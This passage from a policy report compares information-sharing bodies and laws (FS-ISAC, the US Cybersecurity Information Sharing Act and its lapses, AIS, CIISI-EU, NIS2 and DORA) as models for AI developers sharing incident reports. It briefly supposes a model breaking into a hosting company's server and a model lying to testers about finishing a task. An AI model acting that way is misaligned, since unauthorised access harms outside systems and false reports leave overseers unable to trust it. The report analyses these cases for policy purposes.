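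FS-ISAC can reply that large members pay more and that any member can submit a report. The 2016 unit said it would keep the existing methods of passing on information. Small firms can also get cheap services. For example, FS-ISAC has offered banks of any size a simulated attack exercise for $175, after which they can compare their response with unattributed data from their peers. Still, the center decides by tier who receives some alerts and who attends some meetings. Small banks cannot know what the large ones discuss without them, so it is hard to say how much this matters.

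### Whether a warning changed the outcome

Hall, a security specialist at the insurer IAG, said in the Auto Remarketing article that IAG had identified an attacker who was working through Australia's financial institutions in alphabetical order over the course of a day. IAG shared the attacker's methods. Others in the region could then estimate when they would be attacked, and Hall said that they were able to defend themselves.

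This story is plausible, but it is weak evidence. It is one member's account, in an article about awards for people who share information, and it doesn't say how many institutions were targeted or estimate the damage. Comparing institutions near the beginning and end of the alphabet could provide better evidence, because a firm's place in the alphabet has little to do with how good its defences are. If those near the end suffered less, the warning would be a likely reason. Nobody appears to have published that comparison.

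*Year in Review 2025* gives more recent examples. Two intelligence reports about North Koreans who pose as IT workers helped a member identify one who had applied for 12 technical jobs at the firm. Another member learned from FS-ISAC that a supplier had had a data breach, and acted before the news appeared online. The first case is fairly specific, but both come from the center's own publicity. It is also unclear whether the original information in either case came from a competing bank, because government agencies and commercial suppliers contribute to the center's reports too. The examples make it likely that warnings sometimes help, but they do not show how often, or what would have happened without a center.

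### Why banks share

Banks share partly because they face the same outside attackers. George Rettas, a security manager at Citigroup, told the SmartBrief forum that criminals often collude, and said, "You cannot beat a network without being a network yourself." The threat changes, but banks still face it in common. *FS-ISAC releases advisory on hardening cybersecurity from AI* (ABA Banking Journal, April 2026) reported on new advice for the sector about attackers who use AI to find weaknesses in a firm's defences.

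Losses also spread from one institution to another. In DIGIT, Fred Gibbins, the security chief of American Express, described his company as "deeply interconnected" with the rest of the financial system. If one bank cannot process payments, its rivals may soon have problems too. AI developers are less closely connected, and one might even win customers after a competitor's failure, although a bad enough incident could bring stricter regulation for all of them.

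In July 2026 two American bank supervisors, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, encouraged banks to use new Treasury guidance on sharing information about fraud. The guidance widened a safe harbour, or shield from liability, in the USA PATRIOT Act (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC, FDIC encourage banks to share data on fraud*). PCBB had reported in 2019 that many banks feared sharing might break that law. The supervisors did not order any bank to join FS-ISAC, but a bank is under some pressure to follow a suggestion from the agency that examines it.

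Banks are much less willing to share when the audience includes the public or the government. *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* (Pape, 2026) reported that the same banking groups wanted the Securities and Exchange Commission to drop its rule on disclosing breaches and Congress to keep the law that protects confidential sharing. Although these groups have an obvious interest in keeping bad news from investors, their position suggests that they care a great deal about who receives a report.

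GOLD EAGLE, a government scheme that the White House had launched by mid-July 2026, may test this further. It collects information about software flaws from several industries and helps to get patches installed. It relies on voluntary partnerships and involves the Treasury and the Departments of Homeland Security and Defense, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026). *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) relays a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that a bank reporting its flaws could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. If banks keep sending reports to FS-ISAC but hold back from GOLD EAGLE, that would be some evidence for the value of controlling who sees the reports, though the two bodies differ in other ways.

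Finally, most of what banks report reveals little about how they make money. FS-ISAC (2022) found that 24% of the incidents its members reported from January 2021 to January 2022 were phishing campaigns against employees. A bank can describe a fake email in full without disclosing how it prices loans. PCBB advised sharing the attacker's methods and leaving out proprietary practices and customers' details. That advice does little to help an AI developer whose own model caused the incident.

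## The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015: legal protection and two lapses

A sharing center can discipline its members, but only the law can restrain courts, regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers. In the United States, much of the relevant law is in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which the banking groups want Congress to keep. It is usually called CISA 2015, which is easy to confuse with the agency CISA.

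The Act's history offers two ways to check how much legal protection matters. Since 2016 the government has run a free sharing programme for firms that have this protection, and auditors have counted the participants. Congress also let the Act expire twice, temporarily removing the protection from every firm at once.

### What the Act protects

*America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that legal fears kept companies from sharing cybersecurity information before 2015. Its example is the ILOVEYOU virus of May 2000. An information-sharing organisation for financial firms knew about the virus hours before the government did, but did not directly alert the agencies concerned. The example does not show that fear of lawsuits was the reason.

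Suppose again that Developer A's model gets into a hosting company's server through a misconfigured network. If A's report of the incident qualifies under the Act, A gets the following protections and takes on one duty.

| Provision | When A tells other developers | When A tells the federal government |
|---|---|---|
| Shield from lawsuits | Nobody can successfully sue A for sharing the report | The same, but generally only if A uses a channel run by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) |
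| Antitrust exemption | The exchange does not break antitrust law | Not relevant |
| Public-records exemption | Not relevant, since such requests go to public bodies | Agencies must withhold the report from people who request it |
| Legal privilege and trade secrets | No equivalent clause | Sharing does not waive the protections A already has |
| Limit on regulators | No equivalent clause | Regulators may not use the report to act against A's lawful activities, but may consult it when they write rules for information systems |
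| Personal data | A must first remove details that it knows identify someone and that have nothing to do with the threat | The same, and agencies must remove any that remain |

The legal protection covers only the sharing, so the hosting company could still sue A over the break-in. The limit on regulators protects only lawful activities and does not stop an agency from learning the same facts in another way.

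The gap in the privilege clause matters most to competitors that share information with each other. If Developer A's lawyers write a candid analysis of what went wrong, A can give it to the government without losing privilege, but the Act doesn't extend that protection to sharing it with Developer B. A careful legal department would probably send B the technical facts and withhold the analysis.

The Act's antitrust exemption covers exchanges of threat information and help in dealing with a threat, but it explicitly excludes price-fixing, boycotts, and exchanges of customer lists or future competitive plans. A report that describes an unreleased model might come close to sharing future competitive plans.

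One clause gives graded consent some legal force. A company that receives information under the Act must comply with any lawful restrictions the sender placed on its use or further sharing. If A tells B to use a report only for repairs, the Act requires B to comply, in addition to any duty under the pool's rules. The Act sets no specific penalty for a breach, but it protects only conduct that follows its terms, so B would probably lose its immunity if it passed the report on against A's wishes.

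### Two definitions

All of this depends on whether a report contains a "cyber threat indicator" or a "defensive measure". Both definitions are now in section 650 of title 6 of the U.S. Code. An indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" at least one of the following:

- malicious reconnaissance, such as unusual traffic that probes a system for weaknesses
- a security vulnerability, a way to exploit one, or a way to defeat a security control
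- a way to trick a legitimate user into letting an attacker in
- malicious command and control, meaning the remote direction of a compromised machine
- the actual or potential harm from an incident, including a description of any stolen information
- any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, unless another law forbids its disclosure

A defensive measure is an action, device, technique or similar step, applied to an information system or the information on it, that detects, prevents or mitigates a known or suspected threat or vulnerability. The definition excludes measures that break into or substantially harm someone else's system without consent.

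Both definitions rely on the term "cybersecurity threat". This is an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of the system or its information. An action that only violates consumer terms of service does not count.

### How the Act applies to AI incidents

The Act does not specifically address AI (Congressional Research Service, *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, 2026), but its wording is broad enough to cover some AI incidents. The readings below follow from the text, though a court might take a narrower view.

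The Act applies most easily to the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who copies them can run the model. If an intruder takes developer A's weights, A can tell other developers how the intruder got in, which addresses the intruder used and which files are missing. A rule that detects similar copying would be a defensive measure. It is less clear whether A could add a full account of how someone could misuse the model. The account would describe potential harm, but A would have to show that this much detail was necessary.

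Copying a model by distillation is harder to fit under the Act. A competitor opens ordinary accounts, asks the model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The competitor doesn't break into anything and may have only violated the terms of service. Whether the exclusion applies could then depend on whether a business account has "consumer" terms. CNAS wants Congress to explicitly cover signs of distillation, including unusual query patterns and coordinated extraction attempts.

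Whether the Act covers a poisoned training set depends on how the bad data got in. If an attacker breaks into A's storage and alters the files, the attack harms the integrity of information on A's system, and the Act appears to apply. But an attacker can instead put misleading pages on the public internet and wait for A to collect them. A could argue that this was an unauthorised effort to corrupt its data, but an opponent could reply that A chose to download public pages and that nobody defeated a security control.

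A model can also misbehave without any attacker. The break-in at the hosting company is a breakout, an episode in which a model acts on outside systems without authorisation. The Act's definition of a threat does not mention a human attacker or an intention to cause harm. The faulty network setting also looks like a security vulnerability, a term that covers flaws in processes as well as software. A therefore has a good argument that it could share the setting and the model's route to the server. Its argument for sharing a description of the training that made the model likely to attempt the break-in would be weaker.

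If a model stays inside its test environment but lies to its testers about whether it finished a task, no system's security is at risk, so a report of the incident probably falls outside the Act. Other developers might still want the report badly, because their own models could have the same tendency and no security company would warn them about it.

Specialists disagree more about how much to rely on the old wording than about particular cases. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies share intelligence. He said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover "a lot of what we need for AI", but that an update would help with attacks such as distillation. A CNAS article that Daniel co-wrote puts more weight on companies' uncertainty about which AI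 problems qualify. DHS did not mention AI when it updated its guidance on the law in November 2025. In September 2025 the chair of the House Homeland Security Committee introduced a ten-year renewal with AI amendments that WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025) called relatively minor.

Experts raised a similar concern with the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. They said uncertainty over liability was a key reason for reluctance to share information about AI tools, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). A lawyer who is unsure whether a report qualifies for protection has to assume that it might not, so for a cautious firm, unclear protection may be little better than none.

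### Automated Indicator Sharing

DHS launched Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) in 2016 to carry out the Act. Participants connect their security equipment to a government server, which sends and receives indicators automatically. The service is free and voluntary. It has three collections of indicators: one for federal agencies, one for all participants, and one for firms that sign a further agreement. The operators remove the source's identity and share indicators according to the Traffic Light Protocol. Private contributors have legal immunity, anonymity and limited control over who sees their indicators.

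If legal risk were the main obstacle, firms should have joined AIS and stayed. DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives these figures:

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | Not given |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1,732,389 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4,407,831 |
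| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4,584,463 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12,041,366 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9,888,099 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 809,844 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1,052,596 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10,281,582 |

The number of participants roughly halved in 2021 and in 2024 was still far below its peak. The Act gave firms the same basic protection from 2020 through 2024, so a lack of immunity cannot explain the fall.

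The federal figures make legal risk an even less likely explanation. Federal agencies do not compete for customers and do not need an antitrust exemption, yet the number participating fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024, the same proportion as for the other participants. Something about the service itself probably drove both groups away, although some agencies also received AIS data indirectly and may not have needed a direct connection.

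The indicator counts are a poor guide to how willing firms were to share. The collapse in 2022 happened mostly because one federal participant, which had been supplying about nine million items, stopped. The recovery in 2024 came mostly from one private cybersecurity platform that joined that March and passes on data from its customers. It supplied 89% of the public collection and 83% of the federal one, or about 4.4 million items in each, so it probably sent the same items to both and the total counts them twice. Without the platform's items, the 2024 total would have been roughly 1.5 million, a modest rise on the year before.

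Auditors blamed the decline partly on management. In 2024 they found that the programme had no outreach strategy to recruit and keep firms that supplied data, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The 2025 audit found that outreach was still inadequate. The auditors asked 135 participants for their views, but only 10 replied, all from the private sector. Those 10 found AIS useful, but they are likely to be more satisfied with it than the participants who did not reply.

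Information quality was a problem even while AIS was growing. DHS Office of Inspector General (2020) recommended system upgrades, more staff and better information. Two years later, the inspector general found that the information was still "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats", as quoted in Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*. HSToday reported that operators also had to improve a filter that blocked indicators already known to be harmless.

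Other agencies had similar complaints. The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) combines reviews from seven inspectors general. The Commerce Department reported that many AIS indicators lacked enough context to tell whether they still mattered. One Treasury security team said that information from the agency CISA reached it weeks or months after the attackers had been active. A firm gains little from information that arrives late or without context, even if it has strong legal protection.

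The joint report also shows that immunity did not remove companies' fear of sharing. In its review of 2023 and 2024, the Justice Department reported that some companies still believed sharing could raise legal and competitive issues, including antitrust ones. Some also expected that cooperating with law enforcement would cause business or regulatory problems. Congress had explicitly addressed the antitrust concern in the 2015 Act, but these companies may not have known the law, or may not have trusted it to cover their case. The report does not include the number of companies that held these views.

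The AIS record gives some support for letting contributors choose their audience. DHS found that federal agencies were reluctant to put information in the public collection, and that some had policies that allowed sharing only within their own sector. AIS had no single-sector collection. The evidence from volumes is less clear. Excluding the large private platform, the federal collection received about 900,000 items in 2024 and the public one about 550,000, which is consistent with some contributors avoiding the wider audience. In 2023, however, the two received almost equal amounts.

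AIS also differs from a pool of AI developers in what participants share. The Congressional Research Service's example of an indicator is a malicious website, which is far less sensitive than an account of a company's own failure. CNAS argues that flaws in AIS have unfairly damaged the reputation of the wider law, which it credits with the growth of sharing centers. That may be right, but its main evidence is a letter from industry groups that benefit from the protection, and the banks' center was already 16 years old when Congress passed the Act. The record of AIS shows that immunity is not enough to produce contributions, but not whether firms would share less without it.

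### Two lapses

Congress set the Act to expire after ten years. Its protections lapsed at the end of 30 September 2025 and returned six weeks later, on 12 November, in the bill that ended a government shutdown. They lapsed again for three days after 30 January 2026 and returned on 3 February.

No agency or sharing center appears to have published counts of sharing for the weeks before, during and after either lapse, and the latest federal audits stop at the end of 2024. Such counts would make the lapses a useful natural experiment, because Congress did not withdraw the protection in response to a change in sharing. A sudden drop in October 2025 followed by a recovery in November would be good evidence that the law matters.

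Predictions of the effect of expiry were much easier to find than measurements. CNAS quotes a congressional staffer who thought expiry might cut the flow of threat information by 80 to 90%. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, wrote more cautiously that sharing "may be chilled". Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another firm, told companies to check immediately whether their sharing relationships could continue. Officials who ran AIS also expected its volume to fall. Several of these sources have an interest in renewal or in selling legal advice.

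Daniel's account is the closest to a direct observation of any change in sharing. In October 2026 he told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term extension. He wants the law renewed and had co-written the CNAS warning of a sharp decline, so he had no obvious reason to play down the damage. Still, this is one person's impression of a year in which the Act was in force most of the time, and his organisation consists of companies that had already decided to share.

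He did think the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. If so, the lapses did more to deter firms from joining than to make existing members leave. That would matter for AI developers because most of their sharing arrangements are new or still being planned.

The lapses may also have been too mild to show what a permanent loss of protection would do. Information that firms had shared before the expiry date kept its protection, contracts between members of sharing centers stayed in force, and many companies expected Congress to act soon. It did, and Brown, a lawyer at Wiley Rein, writes that the renewal applied retroactively from 30 September 2025. A company that sent a report during the first lapse therefore appears to have protection now, though it could not have been sure at the time.

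The first lapse also happened during a government shutdown, when federal agencies were not working normally. If counts were published and showed a fall in sharing, it would be hard to tell whether the cause was the missing legal protection or the missing government staff. Figures from a purely private center would avoid most of this problem. FS-ISAC, which gives nothing to government by default, could compare the number of reports its members made in October 2025 with the number in October 2024. A clear drop would be stronger evidence that the lapse was the cause.

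### The dispute over renewal

The February extension lasted until 30 September 2026. A stopgap funding bill then moved the expiry date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). In late November, Congress had still not agreed on what would follow.

Few people in the dispute object to the Act's protections. Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, will support a long renewal only if it includes an amendment that stops officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He objects mainly to the agency CISA and its past work on disinformation. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses him of confusing the agency with the law. Peters has sponsored two bipartisan bills that would extend the Act through fiscal year 2035, one without changes. The Trump administration's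 senior cyber officials also want a simple extension.

Supporters have tried to get around Paul through the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. The House version, passed on 22 July, contains a ten-year extension, but the Senate version does not. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that 35 business groups wrote to the negotiators on 1 November, asking them to keep the House provision. The groups argued that AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws at machine speed, and that defenders need legal certainty to share information quickly enough. The first claim is well supported, but on the second, Starks quotes nothing from the letter about sharing having fallen during either of the two earlier lapses.

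A ten-year extension of the current text would also leave the AI questions open. Daniel prefers a medium-term renewal, which would give Congress time to add the kinds of information that AI companies need to share. The Congressional Research Service raises the more drastic option of requiring some firms to share threat information. Congress moved in that direction with a separate 2022 law that requires critical infrastructure companies to report serious incidents to the government. The rule that puts it into effect missed its October 2025 deadline and has been under White House review since 1 October 2026.

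If the negotiators leave out the extension, the Act will need another stopgap or will lapse for a third time. The next Congress could then take it up under different leaders, since Peters is retiring and Paul may move to another committee.

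## European sharing bodies: voluntary exchange beside compulsory reporting

American firms share threat information under an immunity that Congress has to keep renewing, but European firms have no equivalent. EU law lets them exchange security information voluntarily, requires many of them to report serious incidents to an authority, and applies its usual competition and data protection rules to both. European sharing bodies therefore depend mainly on rules that their members set. If firms share readily under such rules, control over who sees the information may matter more than legal protection.

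### National, sectoral and international centers

For its 2017 study, ENISA consulted public and private bodies in 17 EU member states and found three kinds of center. A national center brings together security teams from many industries in one country. Portugal's center links 31 incident response teams from government, banking, energy, telecoms, universities and other sectors. A sectoral center serves one industry. Poland's banks organize theirs through their trade association, while the Dutch government's cybersecurity center provides the secretariat for centers in several sectors. An international center has members from more than one country. One example, the European financial ISAC, meets twice a year, and its members include representatives of each country's financial sector, national response teams and police agencies.

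ENISA thought trust was harder to build in international centers, because people from different countries approach sharing differently. Lithuania's national forum relies most heavily on personal trust. Experts join it as individuals and stay when they change jobs. That would be risky for AI developers, since an engineer who had read Developer A's reports could move to Developer B and keep reading them.

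Some firms have set up a second body to share information with a smaller audience. *European Sector-Specific ISACs* (2018), from ECSO, a cybersecurity association with many corporate members, describes how European aviation companies set up their own ISAC alongside a wider industry forum, for a limited number of organisations that already trusted one another. Talks had begun three years earlier, and agreeing on a legal framework took much of the effort. A pool that let contributors choose who received each report might have made the second body unnecessary, though the companies also wanted a center with European roots alongside an American one.

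Governments take part in most European centers, but in a limited way. ENISA put participants at 56% private and 44% public. Usually only one or two public bodies attend a given center, mostly for particular sessions. They may also be unable to sign the members' confidentiality agreement because other laws bind them. A contributor cannot rely on the agreement against an agency that hasn't signed it, so it has good reason not to share information with that agency. ENISA provides the secretariat of the financial ISAC and belongs to the energy, maritime and rail ones, according to its *EU Agency for Cybersecurity launches ISAC in a BOX Toolkit*.

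The evidence on passive members is thinner, and ENISA did not count how many members share nothing. Lack of time is one likely cause, since ENISA's *Between the meetings* notes that staff take part in addition to their normal work. Some experts told the agency that membership fees motivate firms to share more, but a firm could just as easily feel that paying the fee entitles it to alerts without contributing any. Some centers use a mailing list that shows all members who supplied each item, which reveals who is not sharing but removes the contributor's anonymity.

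ENISA also recommended that members agree on the cases in which sharing is mandatory. ECSO objected that a center should not impose any mandatory action because this would deter private firms. ECSO's corporate members would have had to comply, so the objection is unsurprising, but it matches practice in other centers, where contribution is almost always optional.

ENISA's *Incentives and Challenges for Information Sharing*, which drew on an expert workshop in July 2010, named poor-quality information, reputational risk and poor management as the most important barriers to sharing. Graded consent directly addresses only reputational risk. It also cannot attract firms that do not know a center exists. ECSO reported that most European energy operators had never heard of the energy ISAC and that few belonged to it.

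### CIISI-EU: payment and market infrastructures

The Cyber Information and Intelligence Sharing Initiative (CIISI-EU) is a closed group for the organisations that process Europe's payments and settle its financial trades. Of the European sharing bodies, it has the most detailed public account of how it works. The European Central Bank's launch announcement, *Major European financial infrastructures join forces against cyber threats* (2020), lists 28 founding participants, including Visa, Mastercard, several competing stock exchange groups, nine central banks, Europol and ENISA.

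All the founders belonged to the Euro Cyber Resilience Board, a forum that the ECB chairs, and all of them agreed to join. It is hard to credit this to the confidentiality rules, because a payment company may find it awkward to refuse when its central bank is part of the forum. An organisation from outside the Board has to explain what it would add and how its membership would serve the public interest. The members then vote, and the Board can still object.

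Members sort information into four groups, which Euro Cyber Resilience Board's *Cyber Information and Intelligence Sharing Initiative (CIISI-EU)* (2020) sets out:

- They **must** share what would benefit another member, such as an attack on their own systems or knowledge of an attacker's methods.
- They **should** share what would improve another member's understanding, such as a rule for detecting a malicious program.
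- They **could** share useful internal material, such as procedures and measures of success.
- They **won't** share what the law forbids, such as certain personal data, or information from a source whose quality nobody can measure.

Sharing in the first category is voluntary, although it sounds compulsory. The community rulebook, the Euro Cyber Resilience Board's *Cyber Information & Intelligence Sharing Initiative* (2020), has no legal force. Each member decides which information is important enough to put on the platform and can hold back anything it considers too sensitive. The rule therefore creates an expectation to share, and a firm that withholds information has to justify that decision to itself. This is somewhat stronger than the purely optional sharing at FS-ISAC.

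A clearing house that finds a malicious program on its network enters the program's fingerprint on MISP, an open-source sharing platform that Luxembourg's incident response center hosts for the group. If the entry has no sharing label, the other members must treat it as AMBER. Members discuss the attack on a monthly call and plan to meet in person twice a year. Nobody takes minutes, and what people say must stay within the member organisations unless all the participants agree to release it.

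Links with other sharing communities need every member's consent, although an ordinary decision needs only a majority when consensus fails. One member can therefore block a link to, say, an American center. This strongly protects a cautious firm against a wider audience, but the veto applies to the whole group's links rather than to individual reports. In a pool of six AI developers, one reluctant firm could block a link that the other five wanted.

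The rules do less to protect contributors' anonymity. The principle headed "source protection" is only an instruction to follow the Traffic Light Protocol, which does not hide who sent a report. On a call with 28 organisations, everyone also hears who is speaking.

An outside company, Security Alliance, does much of CIISI-EU's analysis. It reads what members put on the platform, joins their calls, and combines their reports with its own knowledge to produce monthly summaries and a report for senior executives every six months. Most European centers keep security companies out, but CIISI-EU admits this one as a service provider rather than a member. Each member has its own contract with the company, on common terms and for the same fee. The group keeps the sharing platform separate from Security Alliance so it can replace the company without losing the platform.

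The outside company has a binding contract with each member, but the members' promises to one another under the rulebook are not legally binding. If one member breaks the rules, another can complain in confidence to the secretariat, which investigates and may issue a warning. If the problem continues, the whole group discusses it, and a majority can expel the member as a last resort. An expelled member must delete the data it received and gets no refund for that year. AI developers would probably also want a contract among themselves, because a leak about a rival's model could be worth far more than a year's fees.

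Supervisors stay outside the group, but some central banks both run payment systems and supervise the firms that use them. These banks must keep an information barrier between their security operations and their supervisory staff "to the extent permitted by law", so a legal duty to pass on information would override the barrier. Other members have no obvious way to check that the barrier works and have to trust the central bank. That may be easier for a payment company than for an AI developer dealing with a new regulator.

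To identify silent members, the organisers proposed to track the share of members that miss more than one call or meeting, which members attend without speaking, and how each member's contributions compare with the average. They would also count departures. These are nearly ideal measures of whether firms contribute and stay, but no results appear to be public. The Board published its 2020 account before members had begun to exchange technical data on the platform, and the ECB's current page on the scheme, *Euro Cyber Resilience Board for pan-European Financial Infrastructures*, gives no participation figures.

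A practitioner who helped create CIISI-EU wrote in Computer Weekly that its principles had since become the basis for similar groups in several countries. This suggests that other organisers liked the design, but it does not show that members of the original group share much.

### Voluntary exchange and compulsory reports in the same law

Two EU laws, as adopted in 2022, combine compulsory reporting with voluntary information exchange. The NIS2 directive covers many critical sectors, including energy, transport, health and cloud computing, and each member state writes it into national law. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) applies directly to financial firms.

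| | NIS2 | DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary exchange between firms | Article 29: threats, near misses, vulnerabilities, attackers' methods and advice on defences | Article 45: cyber threat information and intelligence, within trusted communities of financial firms |
| Notice of membership | Firms must tell their authority when they join or leave a sharing arrangement | The same |
| Compulsory incident reports | Article 23: significant incidents, with an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and normally a final report a month later | Article 19: major incidents involving information technology, in an initial, an intermediate and a final report |
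| Voluntary notice to an authority | Article 30: other incidents, threats and near misses | Article 19: significant cyber threats |

RGPD's *Cybersecurity information-sharing arrangements* reproduces Article 29 of NIS2, which explicitly includes near misses. The article also extends to "other entities not falling within the scope of this Directive" where relevant, so an AI developer that NIS2 does not otherwise cover could still take part. But the information shared must concern cybersecurity, so a report that a model lied to its testers would probably not qualify, as under the American Act. The EU's AI Act has separate incident duties for developers.

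DORA and NIS2 allow firms to keep the content of their exchanges private but not their membership. *DORA NIS2 Information Sharing Arrangements*, from the Belgian association Cyber Security Coalition, quotes the DORA rule that financial firms must notify their authority once their membership is confirmed or ends. NIS2 has a similar rule, which Finland interprets broadly. Fimea, the country's medicines regulator, tells firms in its *Frequently asked questions* (2026) that even being on an industry mailing list run by the national cybersecurity center counts as participation. Notifying the authority seems a small burden, and it lets the authority identify which firms may hold information about an incident.

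Compulsory reporting can also override a contributor's label. Suppose Developer A's model breaks into a European hosting company, and A sends the company an explanation marked AMBER+STRICT. If the incident is significant, NIS2 requires the hosting company to report it, including its severity and impact and, in the final report, its likely cause. The label does not remove that duty, so A has much less control over what the company tells the authorities than over which rivals hear about its mistake.

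### Whether a voluntary notice creates new duties

Article 30 allows firms to notify an authority or response team of events that they do not have to report. Prighter's *Chapter 6 (Art. 29 — 30) — Information Sharing* gives the opening of the article. Firms covered by the directive can voluntarily report any incident, threat or near miss. Those outside it can also report threats and near misses, but can report incidents only if they are significant.

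A voluntary notice cannot by itself create new duties for the firm that submits it, though the directive makes an exception for the investigation and prosecution of crimes. An unsigned guide, *Information Sharing*, describes this protection as no penalty for volunteering information. That is accurate about the act of notifying but could mislead a cautious firm about what may follow.

A voluntary notice can still draw attention to duties that the firm already had. If a company describes an event as a near miss but the authority concludes that it was a significant incident, the company was already required to report it. The preamble to NIS2 also allows the European Union's national authorities to begin supervising a less critical firm when information from almost any source suggests a breach, and it does not clearly exclude the firm's own voluntary notice. A lawyer might therefore advise a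 reluctant company to tell its peers and not the authority.

### Competition law

EU law prohibits agreements and coordinated conduct that restrict competition, which can include exchanges of information between rivals. BIAC's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), a paper from the group that represents business at the OECD, discusses two rulings by the EU's highest court. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the court held that a single meeting about future conduct could break the law. In *Banco BPN* (2024), it held that an exchange of commercially sensitive information could break the law by itself, without proof of any effect on the market.

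Most attack data carries little risk under these rulings, because an attacker's internet address reveals nothing about a victim's prices or plans. Developer A's account of its own failure needs more care. If A writes that it will delay a new model by two months to repair the fault, a rival could keep its prices high or postpone its own release. The other developers need to know about the fault to fix their own systems, but they don't need to know A's release date.

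The European Commission's 2023 horizontal guidelines explain how the Commission applies the law to cooperation between competitors. They treat future strategy and important features of future products as sensitive, and they cover one-way disclosures. One safeguard they suggest is a "clean team", a small group of employees who receive the information in confidence and have no part in commercial decisions. Using a clean team is similar to choosing the audience in graded consent, except that it selects people within each company as well as the companies.

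BIAC complains that the guidelines do not provide a safe harbour and leave firms with "little practical certainty". It lobbies for businesses that would benefit from one, but the EU acknowledges a similar problem in the preamble to NIS2, which says that uncertainty about competition and liability rules seems to have inhibited intelligence sharing. The preamble also requires sharing arrangements to comply with competition rules. The directive makes clear that governments want firms to share, which may reassure the firms' lawyers, but it does not settle what firms may lawfully share.

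Some of BIAC's advice for staying within competition law also conflicts with how CIISI-EU builds trust. BIAC recommends documented agendas and minutes for every meeting between competitors. CIISI-EU's calls have agendas but no minutes, which probably lets participants speak more freely. An AI pool could compromise by having a lawyer present and recording the topics and attendees, but not the details of each incident.

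A closed group can also raise competition concerns if membership gives firms a commercial advantage. The European Commission examined who could use a shared claims data system run by Insurance Ireland, a trade association, and in 2022 accepted commitments to make access transparent and non-discriminatory. If six large AI developers formed a pool and turned away a smaller rival without clear criteria, the rival might complain on similar grounds.

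### Personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when shared information relates to an identifiable person. This can include IP addresses and email addresses, which security teams routinely exchange. The preamble to NIS2 lists legal obligation and legitimate interest as possible legal grounds for sharing. Firms sharing with each other would usually have to rely on legitimate interest. A firm must then show that the sharing is necessary and that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh its interest.

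CIISI-EU is more relaxed in its guidance. It accepts that addresses may be personal data but assumes that members probably can't connect them to a real person. It also tells members to make sure they share no personal data. Members can share addresses and follow that instruction only if the assumption is right. The sender's address in a fake email may belong to an invented person, but it may also belong to someone whose account the attacker stole.

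An AI developer's obligations under the GDPR would depend on the incident. A report about a model in a test environment might contain no personal data. If a customer used the model to plan an attack, the conversation records could identify the customer and other people, and the developer would have to remove whatever the recipients did not need. Sending the rest from Europe to a developer in the United States could also trigger the GDPR's separate rules on international transfers.

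The American approach requires less judgement from firms, because they have to remove only the personal details that they know are unrelated to the threat. NIS2's liability protection is narrower than the 2015 Act's immunity. Under NIS2, the mere act of reporting an incident to the authorities does not increase a firm's liability, but there is no matching clause for reports to competitors. However, NIS2 has no expiry date, so European firms do not have to wonder whether permission to share will end in December.

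### Participation figures

The available figures measure only membership. None of these bodies appears to have published how many reports its members make or what share of members make any.

| Body | Date of figure | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal's network of response teams | 2017 | 31 teams |
| Poland's banking center | 2017 | 23 banks, or 83% of the commercial banking sector |
| HealthCERT, Norway | 2017 | About 400 |
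| European energy ISAC | 2017 | 22 organisations |
| CIISI-EU | 2020 | 28 organisations |

The Polish figure is the most informative because it gives a share of the sector. It suggests that competing firms will join a center without American-style immunity. But ENISA also lists the Polish center among those created partly because of regulatory requirements, so some banks may have joined to satisfy the law. The figure does not show how many of the 23 share reports of their own.

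Better data on whether firms join and stay in sharing arrangements may already exist. NIS2 and DORA require firms to notify authorities when they enter or leave an arrangement, so national authorities should be able to count both and see whether firms left after a leak or a change in the rules. They would have to separate real sharing groups from mailing lists, or Finland's total would be misleadingly high. The notices would also not show which firms contribute information. Only the centers could supply that data, and CIISI-EU has at least worked out what to count.

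## The Frontier Model Forum agreement: AI developers sharing since 2025

Six frontier developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have shared safety and security information through the Frontier Model Forum since March 2025. Like the European bodies, they rely mainly on rules they agreed among themselves.

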